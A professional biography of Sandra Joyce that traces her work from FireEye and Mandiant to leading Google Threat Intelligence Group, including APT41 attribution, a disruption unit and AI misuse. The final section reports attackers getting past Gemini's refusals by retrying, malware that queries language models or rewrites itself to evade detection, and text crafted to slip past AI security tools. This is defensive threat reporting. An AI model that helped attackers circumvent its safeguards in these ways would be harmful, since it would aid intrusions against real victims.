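# Sandra Joyce: a professional biography, from FireEye and Mandiant to Google Threat Intelligence Group

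## Who is Sandra Joyce, and how did she come to lead Mandiant Intelligence?

Sandra Joyce leads Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks state-backed and criminal hackers and publishes its findings. She has been a vice president at Google since November 2022, two months after the company completed its purchase of Mandiant, the security company whose intelligence arm she had run since 2017. The most reliable dates for her career come from Crane NXT's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the payment-technology company filed with the US securities regulator. Joyce has sat on Crane NXT's board since 2024. Much of the other information about her career comes from short biographies from her employers and conference organisers. Most of these are undated, and they conflict on some points.

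Her field, threat intelligence, is the collection and analysis of information about who attacks computer systems, how and why, so that others can defend against them. The attacker, known as a threat actor, may be one person, a criminal group or a state-backed team. Much of the work starts after a break-in. Between July 2014 and May 2016, for instance, intruders worked inside the network of a large corporation, and 30 per cent of the machines they reached were related to a subsidiary that made medical devices. They installed a keylogger, a program that records what people type, and obtained one of the victim's digital certificates, which a software maker uses to show that a program is its own.

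Analysts at FireEye, the company that then owned Mandiant, compared those traces with another case. In May 2015 someone had broken into a biotech company and copied clinical-trial data, using the same keylogger sample and malware signed with the medical-device maker's certificate. The analysts took the match as only some indication that one operator had run both campaigns at the same time. They filed both with a growing set of related break-ins, and in August 2019 FireEye named the group behind them APT41 and published its findings. The study now circulates under the company's later name, as Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation*. "APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, a term the US Air Force coined in 2006, according to The Wire China's *Who is APT41?* (2022).

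To get into a network, an attacker often needs an exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw. In HSToday's *GAME OVER*, FireEye staff described APT41's members exploiting flaws within days of their becoming public. The group did not depend on zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. Threat intelligence teams sell this kind of information because it helps customers see which software updates can't wait.

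### From Battelle to FireEye

Joyce's earliest civilian post on record was at Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Ohio that does much contract work for government. She worked there in Intelligence & Mission Support from 2003 to 2015, dealing directly with government agencies around the world, according to *Sandra Joyce*, the biography on Crane NXT's website. Her intelligence career seems to have begun earlier, in about 1999, since Google Cloud's 2026 speaker biography, *Sandra Joyce*, credits her with 27 years of intelligence experience. Neither biography covers the roughly four years before Battelle.

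In 2015 she moved to what Crane NXT calls "Mandiant (formerly FireEye, Inc.)". The companies in this part of her career changed names and owners several times.

In 2004 Kevin Mandia, a former Air Force officer, founded the business that became Mandiant, which became known for investigating computer break-ins. FireEye, best known for appliances that protect computer networks, bought it for $1 billion in December 2013. Mandia joined FireEye as chief operating officer as part of the deal, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Kevin Mandia*, and later became its chief executive. In January 2016 FireEye bought a second firm, iSIGHT Partners of Texas, which sold intelligence on criminals, activist hackers and spies by subscription. The price was $200 million, plus another $75 million if certain targets were met, according to *FireEye Makes a Big Acquisition* (Hackett, 2016).

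The two purchases complemented each other, because Mandiant's investigators saw attacks from inside the victim's network and iSIGHT's researchers watched the attackers themselves, a viewpoint that Dave DeWalt, then FireEye's chief executive, described to Hackett as "attacker out." In June 2021, FireEye agreed to sell its products and the FireEye name to Symphony Technology Group for $1.2 billion. The rest of the company, including the investigators and intelligence analysts, continued as Mandiant. Google announced in March 2022 that it would buy Mandiant for $5.4 billion, and closed the deal in September.

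So when a recent biography has Joyce at Mandiant in, say, 2019, it means the company that everyone at the time knew as FireEye.

### Did she work at iSIGHT?

Given her start date, she may have joined through iSIGHT. The firm was still independent in 2015, and the intelligence business she later ran had absorbed its staff. At least two of her colleagues came from iSIGHT. John Hultquist led its cyber espionage practice before the purchase, according to MIT Technology Review's *John Hultquist*, and RSA Conference's *Jayce Nichols* credits Nichols with seven years of building up the intelligence team at iSIGHT and FireEye.

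But those same biographies are also mild evidence against the idea. People who came from iSIGHT were evidently happy to mention it, yet the published accounts of Joyce's career leave it out. They place her at Mandiant from 2015 without further detail. No source found from 2015 or 2016 names her employer in those years.

According to Crane NXT's filing, she "held other roles at Mandiant from 2015 to 2020", but this does not establish whether she started at FireEye or at iSIGHT, which FireEye bought in 2016. The company was called FireEye throughout that period, so the writer was already using "Mandiant" retrospectively and could as easily have applied it to iSIGHT. The dates and the later make-up of her department suggest that she worked at iSIGHT, but not strongly. There is good evidence that she belonged to some part of what became Mandiant from 2015.

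### Head of intelligence at FireEye

Joyce became head of intelligence in 2017, according to iThome's *Sandra Joyce*, a biography for a May 2024 conference in Taiwan. Her previous roles and FireEye's reasons for choosing her are less clear. Biographies from every stage of her career mention earlier positions in product management, business development and intelligence research, but none gives the employer or year for any of them.

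Joyce was promoted while she held the job. The trade news site CyberScoop gave her title as vice president of global intelligence in July 2018. By the 2019 RSA Conference, a large annual meeting of the security industry, she was senior vice president. She appeared there with Mandia in *A View from the Front Lines of Cybersecurity* and spoke about threat actors, their tactics and the trends she expected to matter in the coming years.

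ISSA, an association of security professionals, listed the senior vice president's duties as intelligence collection, research, analysis and support. FireEye sold the intelligence to customers and also used it in its own security products. According to RSA Conference, Nichols, the senior director for collection and research, led more than 50 researchers in over a dozen countries, who were only part of the intelligence operation.

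### The APT41 report

The APT41 report gives the best public view of what the job involved. FireEye released it on 7 August 2019 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. In the announcement, FireEye (2019) quoted Joyce calling APT41 "unique among the China-nexus actors we track" because its members used tools normally kept for espionage in what appeared to be crime for their own profit. Joyce ran the department and presented its finding to the public, but others did the research. Two analysts, Jackie O'Leary and Ray Leong, had worked on the report for months, as FireEye's *State of the Hack* (2019) recounts, and had years of incident response data to sift.

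The analysts had high confidence that APT41 spied for the Chinese state and that the same people also stole for themselves. They traced the group's moneymaking back to 2012, when individual members were targeting video game companies. In one case, the hackers used their access to a game's servers to create tens of millions of dollars' worth of its virtual currency in under three hours and credited it to more than 1,000 accounts. In another, they tried to hold a game company to ransom by encrypting its files, but failed because of a typing error.

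Part of the evidence for moonlighting is the timing of APT41's activity. The group was most active at game companies between six in the evening and seven in the morning, China time, and at other targets between two in the afternoon and ten at night. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, since the hours overlap and the figures pool several years of activity, as Mandiant concedes. The evidence behind Joyce's word "unique" is more telling. Two of the malware families that APT41 used for profit, HOMEUNIX and PHOTO, were not publicly available, and the analysts had otherwise seen them only with Chinese espionage groups. Even so, her claim covers only the groups that FireEye tracked, and her "what appears to be" is as cautious as the report.

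The analysts were less sure who employed these people. They had moderate confidence that the members were contractors, partly because they thought a state employee would be unlikely to risk using the same tools for private theft year after year. They also allowed that APT41 might have been a full-time state team whose members earned extra money on the side.

Deciding which break-ins belonged to the group was hard because Chinese espionage groups share tools. At least 14 of them had used HOMEUNIX. Early public reports had assumed that only one group used another program, HIGHNOON, better known as Winnti, and so lumped several groups together. FireEye had made a similar mistake with its own older labels, GREF and Mana, and had to separate the activity it had grouped under them. Because a shared tool was weak evidence by itself, the analysts looked for other links. One was an email address used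 to send a malicious message to a Taiwanese newspaper in August 2016 and another to a cryptocurrency exchange in June 2018, which linked a spying operation to a probable theft.

FireEye also left some cases out. In 2017, attackers hid malicious code in CCleaner, a clean-up utility, and 2.27 million customers downloaded the infected version. The attack had several features in common with APT41's work, including a piece of malware that APT41 had used, but FireEye declined to attribute it.

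Other companies had their own names for some of the same activity. CyberScoop's *Meet APT41, the Chinese hackers moonlighting for personal gain* noted the overlap with groupings called Barium and Winnti. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Chinese government hackers suspected of moonlighting for profit*, matched Winnti with APT17, a different group tracked by FireEye. In July 2026 Joyce's current organisation, Google Threat Intelligence Group, renamed APT41 SPIRE CASTLE. Its *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) uses "CASTLE" for groups from China.

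Chinese officials did not immediately respond to Reuters in 2019, and Beijing has repeatedly denied accusations of widespread cyber espionage. In 2020 the US Department of Justice announced three indictments aimed at APT41. Indictments are only accusations, and the Justice Department may have used some of the same evidence as FireEye. But they show that prosecutors, and not just a company that sells intelligence, thought the group was real enough to charge people. Exposure did not stop the group. The Wire China reported that by 2022 analysts were attributing to APT41 an attack on six US state governments through a flaw in an application for tracking livestock disease.

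### Executive vice president

Joyce was executive vice president for Global Intelligence and Advanced Practices from August 2020 to November 2022, according to Crane NXT. Her core work stayed the same. MIT Technology Review's *Sandra Joyce*, from 2021, lists collection, research, analysis and support services for intelligence customers and for Mandiant's products, in nearly the same words that ISSA had used for her earlier, more junior title.

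She gained a role in dealing with governments. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, lists government relations and public policy development among her responsibilities as executive vice president. The Org's *Sandra Joyce*, on a website that compiles company organisation charts, includes "Government Affairs" in her title. The Org is a weak source for exact wording, and The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reports from the Front Lines of Cyber* (2022), the notice for a briefing she gave that February, still used the "Advanced Practices" title. If her title changed, it probably did so late in her time at Mandiant, or both titles may have been in use at the same time.

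She held the job while the company changed its name and was then sold. During that time, the company also investigated the SolarWinds compromise, a break-in that reached US government agencies through a supplier's software, and helped Colonial Pipeline respond to the ransomware attack of May 2021. Her biographies do not connect her personally with either case.

### Military service, teaching and degrees

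For most of this time Joyce was also an officer in the US Air Force Reserve. Biographies differ on whether she still is. Crane NXT calls her an "active Lieutenant Colonel". The page is undated, but an older version, with a photograph filed in June 2024, already used the phrase, so the company has probably kept it since she joined the board. Aspen Digital also gives her rank as lieutenant colonel.

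Two speaker biographies from 2026 describe Joyce as a retired Air Force Reserve officer. RSA Conference's *Sandra Joyce*, which accompanied a talk on 23 March, gives her 26 years of experience in intelligence, and Google Cloud's biography from later that year gives her 27. ONE Conference's *Sandra Joyce* and National Security Institute's *Sandra Joyce*, both undated, also give 26 years but treat her as a serving officer, so she very likely left the Reserve not long before March 2026. Neither 2026 biography states the rank at which she retired.

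She teaches at the National Intelligence University, the US intelligence community's degree-granting institution, and sits on its Board of Visitors. ISSA listed her on the faculty when she was senior vice president at FireEye, so her teaching there goes back at least that far.

Joyce's first degree is in German. She has four master's degrees, in international affairs, cyber policy, military operational art and science, and science and technology intelligence. She added an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while working at FireEye. She was still completing it in 2020, according to ChIPs Network's *Sandra Joyce*, and had finished by 2021, according to MIT Technology Review. She is now working on a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University as a fellow of its Alperovitch Institute. According to Aspen Digital, the doctorate is in the university's School of Advanced International Studies.

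## What does she run at Google?

Joyce runs Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which combines Mandiant's intelligence arm with a hacker-tracking team Google already had. The group can see more than Mandiant could because attackers also use Gmail, Android phones and Google's cloud. It can also do more about what it sees, and in March 2026 Joyce launched a disruption unit to do so.

### From Mandiant Intelligence to GTIG

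Google agreed to buy Mandiant for $23 a share in cash (Google Cloud, *Google Announces Intent to Acquire Mandiant*, 2022). After the sale closed in September 2022, Mandiant joined Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other organisations, but kept its brand (Google Cloud, *Google Completes Acquisition of Mandiant*, 2022). In *Google + Mandiant* (2022), the division's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, promised that Mandiant's research would remain available to organisations that didn't use Google Cloud. Mandiant's security and intelligence staff then worked in 22 countries and had customers in 80.

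Joyce's titles are hard to follow because the Mandiant brand remained in use. Crane NXT's filing lists her as vice president of Google Threat Intelligence from November 2022, but biographies from 2024 call her head of Mandiant Intelligence, and an interview from that June, Novinson's *Mandiant's Sandra Joyce, Jurgen Kutscher Talk Post-Acquisition Growth, Innovations* (2024), also placed her at Mandiant. Google probably took her on as a vice president in November 2022. The filing seems to apply her latest title to the whole period since then, much as it uses "Mandiant" for the years when the company was FireEye. If so, her job changed little for at least her first year and a half at Google.

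None of the sources found gives a founding date for GTIG. It existed by April 2025, when SecurityBrief US's *Google Threat Intelligence explains China's evolving cyber tactics* quoted Joyce on its origin: "We put these two groups together and called it Google Threat Intelligence Group." The other group was Google's in-house Threat Analysis Group. The merger probably happened between June 2024 and April 2025, although the earlier date rests on an interviewer's label, which is weak evidence. Mandiant remains a Google subsidiary with a consulting business and its own chief technology officer.

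Google Threat Intelligence, without the word "Group", is also the name of a product sold by Google Cloud. It gives customers access to threat information from Google, Mandiant and VirusTotal, a Google service for checking suspicious files, and comes with an AI assistant for searching that information.

The two teams' records took longer to merge. For instance, Mandiant's analysts called one Russian group APT28, while the Threat Analysis Group called it FROZENLAKE. In July 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group began replacing both sets of labels with two-word names, and the Russian group became LAKE RELIC. The second word gives the group's country or type: RELIC for Russia, CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea and COMET for criminals. The analysts started with several dozen of the most active groups. Activity they have not yet sorted keeps the old prefix UNC, for "uncategorized".

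CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion?* criticized the new naming system for giving security teams one more to learn, built much like that of CrowdStrike, a rival that uses PANDA for China and BEAR for Russia. That is a fair complaint from outside Google, but inside the company the change replaced two systems with one. A single system for the whole industry would be difficult anyway. No two companies see the same activity, so one company's group seldom matches another's exactly, as the confusion over Winnti had already shown.

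### What the group can see and do

Mandiant's investigators work from the victim's side, but Google can often see the attacker's side as well. Joyce told Novinson that Google's data gave her team an "almost planetary view" of threat actors. The phrase is promotional, but one recent case shows what she meant.

A Chinese group was using Google Sheets to run its break-ins and steal data. It had not hacked Google Sheets and used it as any customer could, so the traffic blended in with ordinary office work and victims had little reason to notice it. According to *Google Disrupts Chinese Group That Hacked At Least 53 Entities*, Google found confirmed access to 53 organisations in 42 countries and possible access in at least 22 more countries. One compromised system held people's names, phone numbers, and voter and national ID numbers. Because Google ran the service, it was able to disable the group's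 accounts.

Joyce told SecurityBrief US that the group also shares its findings with the people who build and protect Google's products. The group publishes much of its research on Google's blogs, but some warnings are private. In 2026, for example, Google told a software maker about a flaw before criminals could exploit it on a large scale. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) said that her group also passes lessons to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, which uses them to make its models harder to abuse.

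Joyce's team sometimes phones rival companies about threats it sees. After the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020, the team saw someone trying common passwords against many accounts at critical infrastructure across Europe and immediately called CrowdStrike. This was before Google bought Mandiant, so Joyce brought at least this habit with her from Mandiant.

### The disruption unit

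Google had already gone to court to take down two botnets (networks of hijacked devices controlled by one operator), Glupteba in 2021 and BadBox 2.0 in July 2025. Uren (2025) noted in *Google Sharpens Its Cyber Knife* that Microsoft had pioneered this method in 2010 and used it many times since. In the spring of 2025, Joyce was already looking for more ways to disrupt attackers within the law, as she told TechRadar in *China “has completed its journey to cyber superpower”*.

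That August, she announced the plan for a dedicated unit at an event held by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, but gave few details. She said the unit would look for "legal and ethical disruption", according to CyberScoop's *Google previews cyber ‘disruption unit’*, and she asked other organisations to join in. Because the event was about hacking back, Uren suspected that Google wanted to do something bolder than a few more court cases.

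The first big operation attributed to the unit came in January 2026, two months before its formal launch. It targeted IPIDEA, a Chinese company that ran what Google believed was one of the largest residential proxy networks in the world.

Every internet connection has a numerical IP address. Security systems block addresses with a bad record, but they tend not to block ordinary households. A residential proxy network sells the use of household addresses. It routes a customer's traffic through a device in somebody's home, so that the traffic appears to come from there. Some owners install the proxy software knowingly, to earn money from spare bandwidth, but most have no idea they have it, because it came preloaded on the device or hidden in something else they installed. Uren (2026) explained in *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* that IPIDEA also paid app developers to build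 its code into their products.

In one week that January, GTIG saw more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks using IPIDEA's addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. The groups, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, used the network to get into victims' online services and internal systems and to try out passwords. This is strong evidence that IPIDEA was useful to hackers, but weaker evidence for Google's claim that the network's users were "overwhelmingly" bad actors, because a count of hostile groups doesn't show how much of the traffic came from them.

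Google obtained court orders to take down the web domains that IPIDEA used to control devices and market its products. Paganini (2026) reported in *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks* that Google's analysts had identified more than 600 Android apps and 3,000 Windows programs that appeared to connect to IPIDEA's network, and that Google had set Play Protect, Android's built-in security system, to remove and block apps containing IPIDEA's code. Google shared the technical details with other platforms, law enforcement and research firms. Two companies, Spur and Lumen, had contributed their own research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026). The Wall Street Journal expected the operation to cut off more than nine million Android devices.

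Joyce formally launched the unit in March 2026, in her keynote at RSA Conference in San Francisco. It uses court orders, takedowns of attackers' infrastructure, public exposure of hacking groups and changes to Google's own products, according to Washington Technology's *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it ‘offensive’* (2026). "Disrupting threat actors must become the status quo in our industry," Joyce said.

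### Where hacking back begins

Hacking back means breaking into an attacker's systems to damage them or to recover what the attacker took. US law forbids companies from doing this. Some in Congress want the president to license private hackers through "letters of marque", the documents that once authorised privateers to seize enemy ships. The White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said he does not want companies running offensive campaigns.

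Joyce says that her unit does not hack back, and its actions so far are consistent with that. But the line between defense and offense is less clear than her description of the work as protecting "our own platforms" suggests. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, offered a rule of thumb in CSO Online's *The rise of proactive cyber* (2026) that action on your own network sounds defensive, while action on someone else's sounds offensive. Disabling a Google account is clearly defensive by this rule, but IPIDEA's domains did not belong to Google, which needed a court's permission to take them down.

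The security company Sophos found hackers using its firewalls to develop attacks. In 2020 it began planting monitoring software on those devices and used what it learned to fix flaws before the hackers could exploit them widely. Uren thought Google could do the same by changing its terms of service. He preferred this to letters of marque because a company would act only against people attacking its own products. Google's executives have ruled out breaking into adversaries' systems.

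Joyce's main argument for private action is that companies can sometimes do things governments can't because "the private sector operates the very infrastructure that adversaries abuse," as she said in the keynote. The IPIDEA case supports this, since few organisations apart from Google could have removed an app from millions of Android phones.

She also cited the speed of attacks in her argument. Attackers often hand their access to a second group, and the median time before they do so fell from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That leaves defenders almost no time to step in before the handoff. The figure excludes the time the second group then needs to do its work, so defenders may still have time to limit the damage.

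Outside commentators mostly accept the aim but question how it would work in practice. Adam Maruyama, a former Pentagon and NSA analyst, asked CSO Online what happens when a hostile group's servers are in France or Malaysia. He thinks the rules on jurisdiction and coordination with allies are unfinished, and neither Joyce nor her colleagues seem to have answered him in public. Joyce hopes the whole industry will take up this work, but Gerstell pointed out that although Google and Microsoft can do it, a medium-sized company probably can't.

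Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote a report on civil takedowns for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, considers talk of hacking back a distraction. She told Uren that the existing court process works, but "while criminals move in seconds, the legal process can take months." She wants Congress to create a specialised court for takedown cases. Until something like that exists, even a well-resourced unit will probably manage only a limited number of takedowns.

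At the August 2025 event, Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology asked, "Is this working? How do we know?" There is a partial answer for IPIDEA. The number of active addresses at two linked brands, 922proxy and PyProxy, fell by about 99.9 per cent, according to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*. But their back-end servers kept running. Because a domain name only points to a server, the operators got the network collecting data again by connecting directly to the servers' numerical addresses. Many of the hijacked devices also stayed on the market through sister companies. The operation evidently did serious damage but did not put the people behind the network out of business.

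John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, had allowed for this, telling CSO Online that the unit wants operations that have lasting effects or that it can repeat often enough to sustain them. Google repeated this kind of operation in July 2026, moving against a second residential proxy network, NetNut, this time with the FBI and Lumen. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the partners had dismantled hundreds of domains. Google also disabled accounts that NetNut used to control malware, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026). In one week that June, GTIG had seen 316 clusters of threat actors using addresses that it linked to NetNut. It is still unknown whether attackers as a whole now find proxies scarcer or more expensive.

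### Outside posts

Joyce serves on the audit committee of Crane NXT's board. She also co-chairs the Aspen Institute's U.S. Cybersecurity Group, according to Google Cloud's speaker biography, and sits on the strategic council of the Silverado Policy Accelerator and the steering committee of the Ransomware Task Force. The last two roles connect her to people in the debate over disruption. The task force belongs to Stifel's institute, and Silverado's chairman, Dmitri Alperovitch, argued at the August 2025 event that the United States should go on the offensive more often.

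## How did AI misuse become part of her job?

AI misuse became part of Joyce's job when groups her team already tracked began using Gemini, Google's AI model. AI misuse here means any use of AI tools by threat actors to prepare or carry out attacks or influence operations. Google could see what these groups asked Gemini to do, whereas previously Joyce had to judge attackers' use of AI mostly from break-ins and online propaganda.

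### What she said in 2023 and 2024

Joyce's early statements on AI show how little AI misuse her team was finding at the time. Cantos, Riddell and Revelli wrote in *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* (2023) that Mandiant had followed threat actors' interest in AI since at least 2019. Most of the AI use it found was in influence operations, where fake pictures and video have an obvious use. According to Dark Reading's *Cyber Defenders Lead the AI Arms Race for Now* (2023), the only threat actor using AI consistently was DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China operation that had put out fake news videos with an AI-generated presenter. Joyce did not think its campaigns had achieved much.

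Joyce told Dark Reading in August 2023 that Mandiant had not responded to any hacking incident in which AI played "even a minor role, as far as we know." She told The HIPAA Journal that AI held "far greater promise" for defenders because they could direct how it developed.

CyberScoop's *What keeps CISOs up at night?* (2024) covered a press conference in Las Vegas where she spoke in April 2024. Mandiant was responding to more than 1,000 incidents a year, and she said that none yet had AI as "a major or essential component" and that attackers were still in "sort of an experimental phase". This is a weaker claim than the one from August, since it leaves room for AI in a minor role. Her investigators may have begun to see such cases, or she may just have worded it differently.

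Both claims rested on incident response, which is a poor way to detect this kind of help. An investigator in a victim's network can recover a malicious email but usually can't tell whether a chatbot helped write it, while the company that runs the chatbot can. According to ITPro's *Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI*, the two companies reported in February 2024 that Forest Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian military intelligence group APT28, had used language models to research satellite communications and radar imaging and to help with scripts. Joyce's statement two months later could still be true, because this was research and preparation, which wouldn't have shown up in a count of incidents.

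### How a case runs

At Google, Joyce's analysts gained the ability to see how hackers used the company's own AI model, Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes their usual method. They start with government-backed groups they already track through technical signals, such as the infrastructure the groups use. They match those signals to activity on Google's platforms and then, with some help from AI, read what the groups have asked Gemini.

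Many of the requests would be innocent from anyone else, so it matters who is asking. One North Korean group had Gemini draft cover letters and asked it about average salaries, as any job seeker might. The analysts judged that this was probably part of North Korea's scheme to place IT workers in Western companies under false identities and send their wages to the regime. A filter that checks only the text of a request is unlikely to catch this, which is a good reason to involve a threat intelligence team.

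Once the analysts have recognised a group, Google disables the group's accounts. Google DeepMind then uses the findings to strengthen both the model and its classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful use. Attackers sometimes accidentally reveal useful information, as when the Iranian group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt TEMP.Zagros's wider campaign, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), an edition of its recurring public report on AI misuse.

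Disabled accounts show that Google found some misuse, but not how much harm the attackers did or Google prevented, how much the attackers had already learned, or whether they came back under another name. By 2026 some Chinese groups were using tools that open new accounts automatically, so losing one may not set them back much. The reports also contain little about the effect of DeepMind's changes. They announce the changes in nearly the same words in case after case, with no figures for how often the strengthened model refuses.

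### "Overly alarmist"

The January 2025 report was the first large set of results from this method. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that it covered research from 2024. The analysts found government-backed groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, including over 20 groups from China, over ten from Iran, nine from North Korea and three from Russia.

Iranian groups used Gemini most. One of them, APT42, accounted for more than 30 per cent of the Iranian hackers' use and spent much of its effort researching defense experts and writing phishing material. APT41, the Chinese group that FireEye had named in 2019, tried to learn about the systems Gemini runs on but got only public information.

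The analysts concluded that attackers were finding "productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". The attackers were using Gemini to research targets, fix code and translate. Their attempts to bypass its safeguards were crude, and every one the analysts recorded failed.

They could not explain why Russian hackers used Gemini so little. The hackers might have been avoiding a Western platform that could monitor them, running their own models, or using other Western models. The Microsoft and OpenAI findings support the last explanation, at least for APT28. The figures cover only Gemini, so they are a poor guide to which countries' hackers used AI most.

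Joyce presented these findings at RSA Conference that spring. In an April column adapted from her keynote for Google's security newsletter, *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025) wrote that "much of the current discourse can feel overly alarmist." She said attackers were making existing methods more efficient and had not invented new ones. She also described how her analysts used AI. One internal tool summarised thousands of event logs in minutes, a job that had taken hours. Another drafted reports on activist hackers from their social media channels, and an analyst then checked and edited the drafts.

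### Big Sleep

In July 2025 she had a more striking example from the defensive side, involving an AI agent called Big Sleep. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for software flaws, built Big Sleep to find zero-days and introduced it in November 2024.

GTIG had intelligence that attackers were about to use an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program built into many other applications. Big Sleep helped find the flaw, and Google reported it for repair before the attackers could act. In July's *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025) wrote that Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. Without Big Sleep, she explained, a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand while the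 attackers prepared.

The case is good evidence that an agent can save time when analysts already know roughly where to look. It is harder to judge how close the attack was, because Joyce did not name the attackers or explain how GTIG knew their plans.

Her view of the attackers had not changed much. "We're still in the 'before times'," she wrote. Her team had seen AI improve code, deepfakes and phishing emails, but nothing "like an agentic attacker or an agentic attack". She fully expected to see such attacks eventually.

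### PROMPTSTEAL and the change in November 2025

Less than four months later, Joyce (2025) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* for November that threat actors had moved beyond using AI solely for productivity and were "experimenting with deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations".

Her first example was PROMPTSTEAL, a program that steals documents while posing as an image generator. Malware normally contains its commands, but PROMPTSTEAL gets them from a language model while it is running, then uses them to collect details of the victim's computer, copy documents and send everything to the attackers. Security software often recognises malware by fixed pieces of code, so a program that fetches new commands each time it runs could be harder to spot. GTIG had identified APT28 using it against Ukraine in June, the first time GTIG had seen malware query a language model in a live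 operation.

Most of this has independent support. Ukraine's computer emergency team had found the same program, which it called LAMEHUG, in emails sent to government bodies in the name of a ministry representative. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), from the Ukrainian agency that oversees the team, came out in July, more than three months before Joyce's column. Its description of what the program does agrees with GTIG's. But the Ukrainians had only moderate confidence that APT28 was responsible, while Joyce and her analysts named the group without qualification. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, also attributes the program to APT28, but it cites published research, so it may not be separate evidence.

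The technique was new, but it probably didn't give APT28 a new capability, because any competent hacker could have written the commands for copying documents in advance. Neither Joyce nor the Ukrainian agency reported how much APT28 stole this way, or whether the language model made the theft easier.

Joyce's column and her analysts' report, published on the same day, differ on Google's response. She wrote that Google had disabled assets associated with APT28's activity and that DeepMind had used the case to strengthen Gemini. The analysts described those steps for a different program, PROMPTFLUX, and listed none for PROMPTSTEAL, the program APT28 used. She may have conflated the two cases. A stronger Gemini would not have stopped PROMPTSTEAL, which used an open model called Qwen through the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

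Billy Leonard, a technical lead at GTIG, told Axios that Google can add safeguards to Gemini, but he worried that attackers who download an open model may be able to turn its safeguards down. Still, he said, "this isn't 'the sky is falling, end of the world'" (*AI-powered malware is here*, 2025).

PROMPTFLUX did use Gemini. Its author wanted the model to keep rewriting the malware so that antivirus software would not recognise it. GTIG found PROMPTFLUX by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini. The malware was unfinished and could not yet break into anything.

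The analysts opened their report by claiming that adversaries "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Joyce's phrase "experimenting with deploying" fits their evidence better. They described five malware families and classed two, including PROMPTFLUX, as experimental. A third, FRUITSHELL, was in real use, but its AI feature was text meant to get it past AI-based security tools. Martin Kraemer of the security training company KnowBe4 told Assured Intelligence (2025) that two of the five, PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT, would have "limited to no impact" on defenders for now.

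Some attackers had also started to get round Gemini's safeguards, though this change was less publicised. In one case, Gemini refused to help a China-linked group find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. The group tried again and got useful information. According to Joyce, it kept using the same approach for several weeks. Google disabled the group's assets and again gave the findings to DeepMind.

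### Attempts to copy Gemini

By February 2026 the team was also dealing with attempts to copy Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for that month began by describing companies and researchers around the world who were systematically questioning Gemini to train other models on its answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and often legitimate, but Google's terms forbid using it on Gemini without permission. One campaign involved more than 100,000 prompts and seemed aimed at reproducing Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

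Google regards this as theft of intellectual property. The analysts acknowledged that it does not usually put ordinary users at risk, so this part of the work mainly protects Google and other AI developers. They had not seen any state-backed group they track attack a leading model directly.

Those groups had not achieved what the analysts called "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape" either. But the evidence connecting Gemini to real attacks had improved. A threat actor GTIG called UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards, it targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. The analysts could trace the misuse from the prompt to the target, which is much better evidence than a suspicious question. They did not report whether anyone fell for the emails.

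The same report cast doubt on some of the AI tools that criminals sell one another. The makers of one, Xanthorox, advertised it as a custom AI that customers could run privately. In fact it relied on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini. Google shut down the accounts behind Xanthorox that it could identify. Criminals who can't build their own models are easier to cut off, at least while the companies they depend on are looking for them.

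### The zero-day of May 2026

In May 2026, GTIG reported for the first time a zero-day exploit that it believed had been developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. It worked only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. GTIG told the software's maker, which issued a fix.

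The analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. They did not think the model was Gemini, so they had no prompts to read and inferred the AI's role from features of the code that a criminal has little reason to add. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the script was full of tutorial-style explanations, had a tidy, textbook layout and included a severity score that the model had made up.

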